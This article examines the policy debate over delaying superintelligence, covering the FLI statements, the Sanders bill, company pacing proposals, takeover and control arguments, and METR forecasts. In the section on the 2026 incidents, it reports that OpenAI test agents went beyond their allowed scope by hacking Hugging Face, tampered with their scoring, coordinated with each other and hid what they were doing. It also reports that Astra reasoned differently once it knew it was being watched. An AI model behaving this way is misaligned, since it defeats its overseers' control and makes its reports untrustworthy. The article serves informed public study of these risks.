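# Delaying superintelligence as a policy goal, and how much time institutions have to prepare

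## What does it mean to make superintelligence a policy target?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have argued that governments should delay it until developers know how to control it and public institutions are ready. In autumn 2026 some heads of AI companies partly agreed, calling for slower development. Opponents reply that institutions could prepare faster instead, that delay means lost lives and less economic growth, or that delay would increase the danger.

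Much of the dispute is about three lengths of time that are easy to confuse. The time available is how long superintelligence would take to arrive if nobody intervened. The time needed is how long legislators, diplomats and safety researchers would take to prepare. The time added is how long a particular measure would delay superintelligence. A measure is sufficient if the time available plus the time added is at least the time needed. Two people who care equally about safety can therefore disagree about a six-month pause simply because one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2050.

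### The terms, and why their wording matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Some people in the industry think AGI may already exist. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as AGI, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

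Superintelligence lies well above that. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report of an American opinion survey, gives the example of a system that could plan a military campaign, or run a large business, well enough to outmanoeuvre the opposing human organisations. No current model has shown that it can do this. Models do best on tasks with a clear finish, such as a proof or a working program, whereas a campaign goes on for months against opponents who adapt.

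Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run their models, supplied by large stocks of specialised chips. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Many calls for delay are motivated partly by the fear that nobody yet knows how to align a system smarter than the people checking it.

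Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. It is partial when a model writes some of its successor's code but engineers still make the decisions, and "full" only when no human takes part. Nobody had reached the full stage by the end of November 2026, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Recursive self-improvement matters for timing because it could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability in which each advance speeds up the next. Regulators would then have less time to prepare when they most needed it.

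Small differences in the definition of superintelligence greatly change which AI systems a policy covers. In the best-known call for a prohibition, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the term covers AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An American bill of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sets a lower threshold. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives the bill's definition as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that has the means to destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces a summary of the bill with a still wider definition, which is close to AGI because it includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman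 is right about Astra, a ban with that wording could apply to a model that OpenAI has already released, while one with the Future of Life Institute's wording would not.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", on the grounds that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Common Dreams noted that he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. Official US documents issued after the order, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, may therefore use the phrase to mean any kind of AI.

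### What a government could aim at

A government worried about AI can aim at harmful uses, at frontier development as a whole, or at superintelligence alone.

Rules about uses forbid particular things that people do with a technology, such as designing a biological weapon, without restricting the technology itself. They work better against harm that a person causes on purpose than against damage that a system does without being asked, because then there may be no user to enforce the rule against.

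Rules about frontier development apply to the most capable models whatever their purpose, so they cover dangerous systems early but also cover the next model for drug research. Rules about superintelligence are narrower in principle. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence say they want AI tools for medicine, science and energy, and would prohibit only systems beyond human control.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsor, would prohibit the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and permanently outlaw superintelligence.

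The last of those targets becomes less narrow in practice as superintelligence gets closer. A developer cannot know for certain before a training run how capable the result will be, so a law against superintelligence has to prohibit some activity short of building it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who signed the Statement and posts as thezvi, took it to forbid any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He added that people who think superintelligence is many years off should expect almost no effect on AI development in the meantime. But once frontier models come within a step or two of superintelligence, a rule against superintelligence also becomes a rule against building those models, and the promise to leave ordinary AI alone gets harder to keep for the most capable general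 models.

### Forms of delay

Delay here means any policy that makes superintelligence arrive later than it otherwise would. The proposals take four forms.

- A prohibition bans the building of superintelligence until stated conditions hold. Other AI development may continue.
- A pause halts the development of more capable models, for a fixed or an open period.
- Pacing slows capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. One tool for it is a waiting period, a set time during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones.
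- A cap on capability sets a measured level of ability, or capability threshold, that a developer may pass only after showing adequate safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a law of this type: according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would allow the blocking of a model's training or deployment when its abilities exceed set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match.

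These policies would delay superintelligence by different amounts. Suppose it would arrive in four years on the present course. A six-month pause across the whole field would delay it to four and a half years at most. Pacing that cut the speed of progress by a third, starting at once, would delay it to six years. A cap would add no time until the most advanced systems reached the threshold, and would then add however long developers took to produce the safeguards. A prohibition would add however long its conditions took to be met, which could be a year or forever.

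The forms also overlap, since a cap that no developer can satisfy is a pause. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents this as pacing, although for that one model it is a short halt. The choice of word still matters politically. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same passage that urges the industry to slow down. Sanders rejects that middle course, comparing pacing to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff when the driver ought to brake.

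Caps raise a measurement problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports their conclusion that model-by-model approval could give companies a stamp of safety while they carry on as before. The objection also applies to a ban on superintelligence, because whoever enforces it must recognise a forbidden system before it is finished.

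### How the goal entered politics

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Few of these could have been in place within six months, so a six-month pause would have been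 too short for the preparation the signatories themselves called for. The institute's page counts 31,810 signatures, but the pause did not happen.

A second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, took the opposite approach in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it asks for no policy. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, which made it hard afterwards to describe the fear of extinction as one held only by outsiders.

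Superintelligence itself became the target on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition is narrower than the pause proposed in 2023, because models short of superintelligence could keep improving, but it could last far longer because it has no end date. The statement does not specify which scientists count towards a consensus or what level of public support is strong.

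The list of signatories is unusually mixed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch release that the Future of Life Institute's website dates to March 2026, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. It also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Within the month, the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures. Later totals on the institute's pages range from 71,390, which includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, to 134,015, so the exact number is uncertain.

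Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. It can be both a prohibition and a safety requirement, because it would bar everyone from building superintelligence for now and put the burden of proof on those who want to build it, much as a company that wants to sell a new medicine bears the burden of proof.

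Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, criticised the lack of detail, arguing that any body able to stop superintelligence everywhere would need nearly unchecked global power. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners against child labour had rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's analogy is a reasonable defence of signing, but a legislator who wants to turn the Statement into law still has to write the missing test.

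### The poll behind the Statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll along with the Statement, and two of its figures, 64% and 5%, have been widely quoted. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They gave their views on its benefits and risks, and on how companies should develop it, if at all.

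The 64% combines two answers to that last question. Of the whole sample, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34% would allow it only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content with development, whether through normal business processes or at full speed, and 16% had mixed views. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the 5% are those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The same survey also found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but that figure comes from a different question.

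Tegmark said the result showed that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone who did not choose the fastest option, even people happy with ordinary commercial development and people with no clear view. Respondents also read in the poll that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which may have pushed some towards caution. They could support more than one approach, and regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the immediate pause. The sponsor was also campaigning for the policy that the poll tested. It is fair to conclude that most Americans in late 2025 wanted proof of safety before anyone built superhuman AI. The figures are weaker evidence of support for any particular law, and they do not show how much delay people would accept if it required sacrifices from them.

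### From the campaigners to the companies

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country could realistically slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

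Many readers took the employees' statement as a demand to slow AI down immediately. Gold (2026) presented it that way on CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was closer to the text, reporting that the employees wanted the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Having those means would reduce the time needed to put a later delay into effect, but building them would not by itself give institutions more time to prepare.

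Many senior people signed the letter because its request is modest. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The modest request also makes their disagreements harder to see. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google among the doubters. He considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that insiders expect a speed-up, but much weaker evidence that they agree on a remedy.

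From September 2026, the companies' leaders also took up the idea of delay. Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing enough to let safety work keep up, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to invest more in safety and took steps to slow the development of advanced models. But both have continued to release frontier models and, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, say they plan to slow the work rather than stop it.

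Sanders had meanwhile announced his bill on 3 September, and he and Casar presented it in full on 23 September. The bill goes further than the Statement because its ban on superintelligence is permanent, while the Statement's signatories would lift theirs once the two conditions hold. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The November midterm elections then gave Democrats both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This improves the prospects of AI legislation in general, though the president can still veto it.

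Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," though given his use of the word he may have meant AI in general. Free-market analysts offer milder resistance. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, wants light-touch rules that address core concerns without giving up innovation.

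Some proposals between prohibition and open encouragement are more precise about the timing of a delay. *AI 2040: Plan A* envisages a treaty that delays superintelligence by about a decade. In a paper on the best timing for superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours moving fast at first and pausing briefly near the end, when developers can study the finished system or something close to it.

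| Position | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit until conditions are met | No superintelligence before scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Future of Life Institute and the Statement's signatories; Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban |
| Delay by treaty for about a decade | States agree to hold superintelligence off while they prepare | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
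| Pace | Slower capability gains, without a general halt | Amodei and Anthropic; Altman and OpenAI; many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who ask for the tools first |
| Move fast and pause briefly near the end | Quick progress to the threshold, then a short halt for safety work | Bostrom |
| Do not delay | No deliberate slowing | Trump; Londono is close to this in opposing heavy regulation |

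## Why single out superintelligence instead of regulating harms as they appear?

Governments usually write safety rules after a technology has hurt people. American garment, steamboat, mining and airline companies neglected safety to compete until regulators made them bear the cost. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give these examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and expect the same method to work for AI. Many supporters of delay would agree about most AI products but think the method would fail for superintelligence. Their argument has four steps.

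1. Ordinary regulation learns from accidents. Something goes wrong, investigators find out why, and legislators change the rules.
2. A system that people cannot correct may allow no second attempt. If it could stop people from switching it off or altering it, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.
3. Nobody has shown that existing methods of control would work on a superintelligent system.
4. Governments must therefore decide whether anyone may build such a system, and on what terms, before it exists.

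The second step matters most. Few people dispute the first, and developers concede the third. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to" aligned AI that improves itself without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). But new technologies often have unproven controls. Early aircraft did, and engineers learned from the crashes. Lack of proof is a reason to forbid a technology, rather than just build it carefully, only if the first serious failure could be permanent.

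OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that "we can't just be reactive" about superintelligence because it might pose an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On this view, superintelligence needs special rules because its failures might be irreversible. OpenAI also asked governments to leave models below a significant capability threshold free of licences and audits, because their risks resembled those of other internet technologies.

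OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published the same year, described a possible way around the second step. It recommended releasing less powerful systems first and learning from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. This works as long as weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. It would not reveal a system that behaves well while people can stop it but behaves differently once they cannot.

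### Loss of control

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most uncompromising case for singling out superintelligence. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same scores. The system may therefore pursue something its developers never intended. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to shut it down, so people become an obstacle even if the system isn't hostile to them.

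Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower anyone, and would learn whether those methods carry over to a stronger system only by building one. Similarly, engineers can test a space probe for years on the ground but cannot retrieve it after launch to fix a mistake.

Other people close to the field support parts of this account. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that engineers "grow" AI systems from data without knowing how they work inside. He cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens in a model. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that when developers penalise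 a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

The last step in the argument is the least certain. A system with the wrong goals would still need some means of defeating billions of people, and nobody can demonstrate in advance that it would find one. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These estimates concern different questions and rest on personal judgement. Either would justify considerable delay, so the case for delay does not depend on the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

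### Power in too few hands

Even if developers solve alignment, an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever gave it orders. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a tiny group, or even one person, in sole command of the world's superintelligences for some months. The systems would offer that group several courses of action, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

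Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. A ruler whose AI systems did all that work would not need anyone's cooperation, and elections or uprisings might not be able to end that rule. The harm would be as irreversible as a machine takeover, but it would result from successful alignment, so better alignment may make it more likely while reducing the risk of a machine takeover.

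The danger depends on the leading company staying ahead long enough to use its advantage. If several companies reached superintelligence within weeks of one another, they might keep one another in check. Delay does not remove the danger, since a law that confined research to a few licensed laboratories could concentrate power further. Plan A, the policy the AI Futures Project recommends, would try to avoid this by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up.

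### The incentive to strike first

Miotti describes superintelligence as fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's national security institutions. A government that believed this, and thought a rival was a few months from building it, would have a reason to attack first.

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back. If a superintelligence could find or disable the weapons meant for retaliation, the threat to use them would no longer deter an attack. Other countries could then act safely only before the system was running. The country building it could foresee this, and would have a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

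Regulation that waits for harm would come too late to prevent a war over superintelligence, which could start before anyone had built anything harmful. It could start even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, because governments act on what they believe. The danger is still hypothetical, though. It disappears if military planners doubt that any lead in AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent, and Miotti does not cite a government that has concluded it could.

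### OpenAI's argument about understanding

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a further reason for limits, in a post by Altman and Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A year earlier, OpenAI had said only that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*.

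The post does not explain how people would lose control of a system that does what they want, but it could happen as in this example. A finance ministry asks an aligned superintelligence to redesign the tax system and receives a plan of ten thousand interlocking steps. No official can follow the plan, so they ask for a summary, which they cannot check against the plan. They approve the plan because earlier ones worked. The system has followed every instruction, but the ministry is no longer really making the decision. If it insisted on understanding everything, it would fall behind ministries that did not.

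People already rely on experts whose work they cannot follow. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but they can compare survival rates, ask a second surgeon and sue. Shareholders can control directors who know far more about the business than they do. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, therefore goes too far in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by claiming that if models are more capable than the people who train them, people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. Shareholders do, however, depend on auditors and rival managers whose ability is similar to the directors', and no human could play that part for a superintelligence. Another AI might, if people had grounds to trust it, which brings back the third step. OpenAI's more cautious "may" is therefore more accurate than Martin's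 "by definition".

OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but the company names no ceiling. In a message reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had taken a similar position earlier that month, writing that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, welcomed the agreement but pointed out that there would be strong pressure to hand over control anyway, because every known alternative looks worse once superintelligence exists. He concluded that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", and that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one.

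OpenAI's post contains no experiment or formal argument, so it adds little evidence that the danger is real. It matters mainly because a company whose business is building superintelligence concedes that solving alignment would not settle whether to build it.

### What the 2026 incidents show

The best evidence about real systems comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI set hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little human help) to work on cybersecurity tasks in separate closed environments. Some tasks were effectively impossible. In August, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a review of the test. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and tried to interfere with their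 own scoring. Some looked for ways to conceal what they were doing. The agents also got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes a record of the agents' reasoning. The record includes an acknowledgement that breaking into outside systems is beyond the intended scope, followed by "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Whatever went on inside the model, the failure was not a misunderstanding of the rules. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and agents built by Anthropic also hacked outside systems.

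These incidents support the third step of the argument. Training at two leading companies produced agents that crossed a known limit to complete a task, and the barriers around them failed. The incidents offer much less support for the second step. People discovered the breaches, investigated them and tightened their procedures, which is how ordinary regulation is supposed to improve. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but he also says the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

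Acemoglu is more optimistic and sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He thinks models cheat and are overconfident because companies reward them for crude measures such as user approval and task completion. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how a system acquires the wrong goals, but Acemoglu thinks the fault is easier to fix. He would simplify the measures and restrict AI to narrow, specialised uses, which would also mean giving up on superintelligence, at least for now.

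In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the same events. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. They also argue that the public learned of such behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They take this as support for what they call continuity, the idea that mild forms of trouble appear before severe ones.

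Mild harms can warn of severe ones only if people keep seeing them, and there are signs that this is getting harder. When outside testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, it recognised about half the time that it was in a test, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after the testers told it that someone was reading. Neither result proves that Astra was hiding anything harmful, but both make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety. If developers see fewer warning signs in future, they will therefore have less reason to be reassured.

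### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* is the most developed case for treating AI like earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but their views on power, adoption and defence lead them to deny that this must end in a loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Humans today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. They see AI as another such tool. For an AI system to threaten humanity, its greater capability must give it power, and it must then use that power against people. Alignment researchers concentrate on preventing the second step, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. An operator can give the system only the permissions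 a task requires, audit its work, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong.

They also predict that AI will outperform humans by as much as it does in chess in only a few real-world tasks. They concede that a human paired with a chess AI can do little better than play the moves it recommends. But they expect no such gap in forecasting geopolitical events or in persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think trained humans are already near the limit of what is possible. Their scheme depends on this prediction because human oversight is central to it, and overseers will have little to contribute if more and more work comes to resemble chess.

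The Hugging Face incident showed that restricting an AI system's permissions does not always limit its power. OpenAI did not give its agents access to another company's computers, but the agents got it by hacking. A system that can hack can gain power without anyone's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that cyberattack is unusual in this way and that control needs urgent investment. They would treat cyberattack as one specific danger with its own defences, alongside biological weapons and military AI. But their 2025 essay left out military AI, and the case for acting early is strongest for takeover by force and attacks between rival states.

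Kapoor and Narayanan argue that inventions take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did, because organisations have to redesign their work around them. They argue that a bank or hospital will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved itself on small ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone gave it power. This is good evidence about jobs and economic growth, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents caused trouble during testing, before any customer had adopted them. Before these incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for slow adoption. Afterwards, they also acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during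 development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

They also classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one whose true level may be zero and which further research could settle. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the question. The comparison can also support a delay, because the astronomers had seven years to keep measuring before any impact. If research can show whether superintelligence would be controllable, it is valuable to finish that research before anyone builds it, and a delay would make that more likely.

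Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents from any source. Software companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, improving their products and distributing fixes faster, without governments rationing computers. Similar measures for AI would include helping hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, because the techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. Enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, a single leak could defeat it, and governments would end up with lasting control over what people may build and publish. They recall that American officials once treated encryption software as a dangerous export, although it later made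 online banking possible.

These objections are strong against attempts to stop existing capabilities from spreading, but they apply less clearly to a ban on building something more capable than any present model. Copying last year's model may take few resources, but Miotti points out that frontier work needs enormous data centres and advanced chips, and almost all of those chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan. He admits that this bottleneck may not last, because within a few years better algorithms and hardware could reduce the resources needed so much that monitoring becomes impossible.

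Resilience also has a limit. Society recovered from computer worms because people were still in charge after the damage, but if step two is right, they would not be in charge after a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They list many measures that help in any future, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and research funding, and separate them from measures such as releasing open models, which spread power but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue the second group cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI's trajectory changes. Someone who takes step two seriously will worry that the change of course would come too late.

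On the evidence so far, their framework is a good guide to the AI products most people use and a strong argument for defences that governments should build anyway, but it does not show that a loss of control could be reversed.

### Is superintelligence too vague to legislate on?

To ban superintelligence, a legislature must first be able to define it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the concept "slippery" and deny that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale. *At a glance*, their guide to their essays, lists one from May 2025 whose subtitle states that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If that is right, a legal threshold would not correspond to any real change in danger. There are also competing definitions of what the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets, which strengthens the objection because people who risked prison under the bill would need to know in advance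 what it forbids.

Miotti defines superintelligence by its power, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. A system that can overpower a state's security forces is dangerous whatever its score on any test. But a regulator cannot use that definition to judge a particular model, because nobody could safely test whether the model has that ability.

When a danger is hard to define, legislators often regulate something measurable that accompanies it. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit blood alcohol instead of defining impairment, even though some drivers are dangerous below the limit and others are steady above it. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that international inspectors oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. In November 2026 it suggested thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Any such measure will sometimes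 be wrong in both directions. A compute limit, for instance, would miss a dangerous model that needs little compute and catch a harmless one that needs a lot.

A law can also put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI suggests that companies should pass the first threshold only if they can show that people are able to monitor the model. A regulator could apply that rule without deciding whether the model counts as superintelligent. It would still have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, but engineers can study that question on current models.

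Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions whether they would ban models that anyone can download, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers may travel. If supporters cannot state a limit, it is reasonable to expect their demands to keep growing as models improve. Any law would also need to set its threshold below the level of capability lawmakers fear, because tests can underestimate a model and some models can recognise when they are being tested. The less lawmakers trust the tests, the wider that margin must be, and a wider margin will hold back more models that are useful and harmless.

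## How soon might superintelligence arrive?

Forecasters estimate the time available either by extending the trend in AI progress or by asking people who follow the field for a date or a probability. Extending a trend keeps the forecast close to data, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that the underlying test measures something important. Survey respondents can consider factors that no test captures, but their answers change with the wording of the question. As of December 2026, the best-known trend suggested that AI would be able to complete a year-long software project sometime between 2028 and 2030, while forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2050 and beyond.

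### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR, the nonprofit that helped review the Hugging Face incident. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR would expect it to complete half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

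METR builds the number in four steps.

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
2. It gives the model the same tasks, six times each, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
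4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success and *b* sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. Take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 50% horizon as about 12 hours and its 80% horizon as about 70 minutes, which implies that *b* is roughly 0.6. On that curve the model would succeed at about three-quarters of two-hour tasks and a third of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 95% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. That last figure stretches the curve a long way, and METR does not publish horizons for such high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

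A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could use the model with confidence, but would otherwise have to check everything.

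### Where the measurements stand

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) updated the test in January with more long tasks, the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but METR also found that the trend depends on which tasks the test includes. The update raised the estimated horizon of the same model, GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because the tasks changed and slightly because the testing software did.

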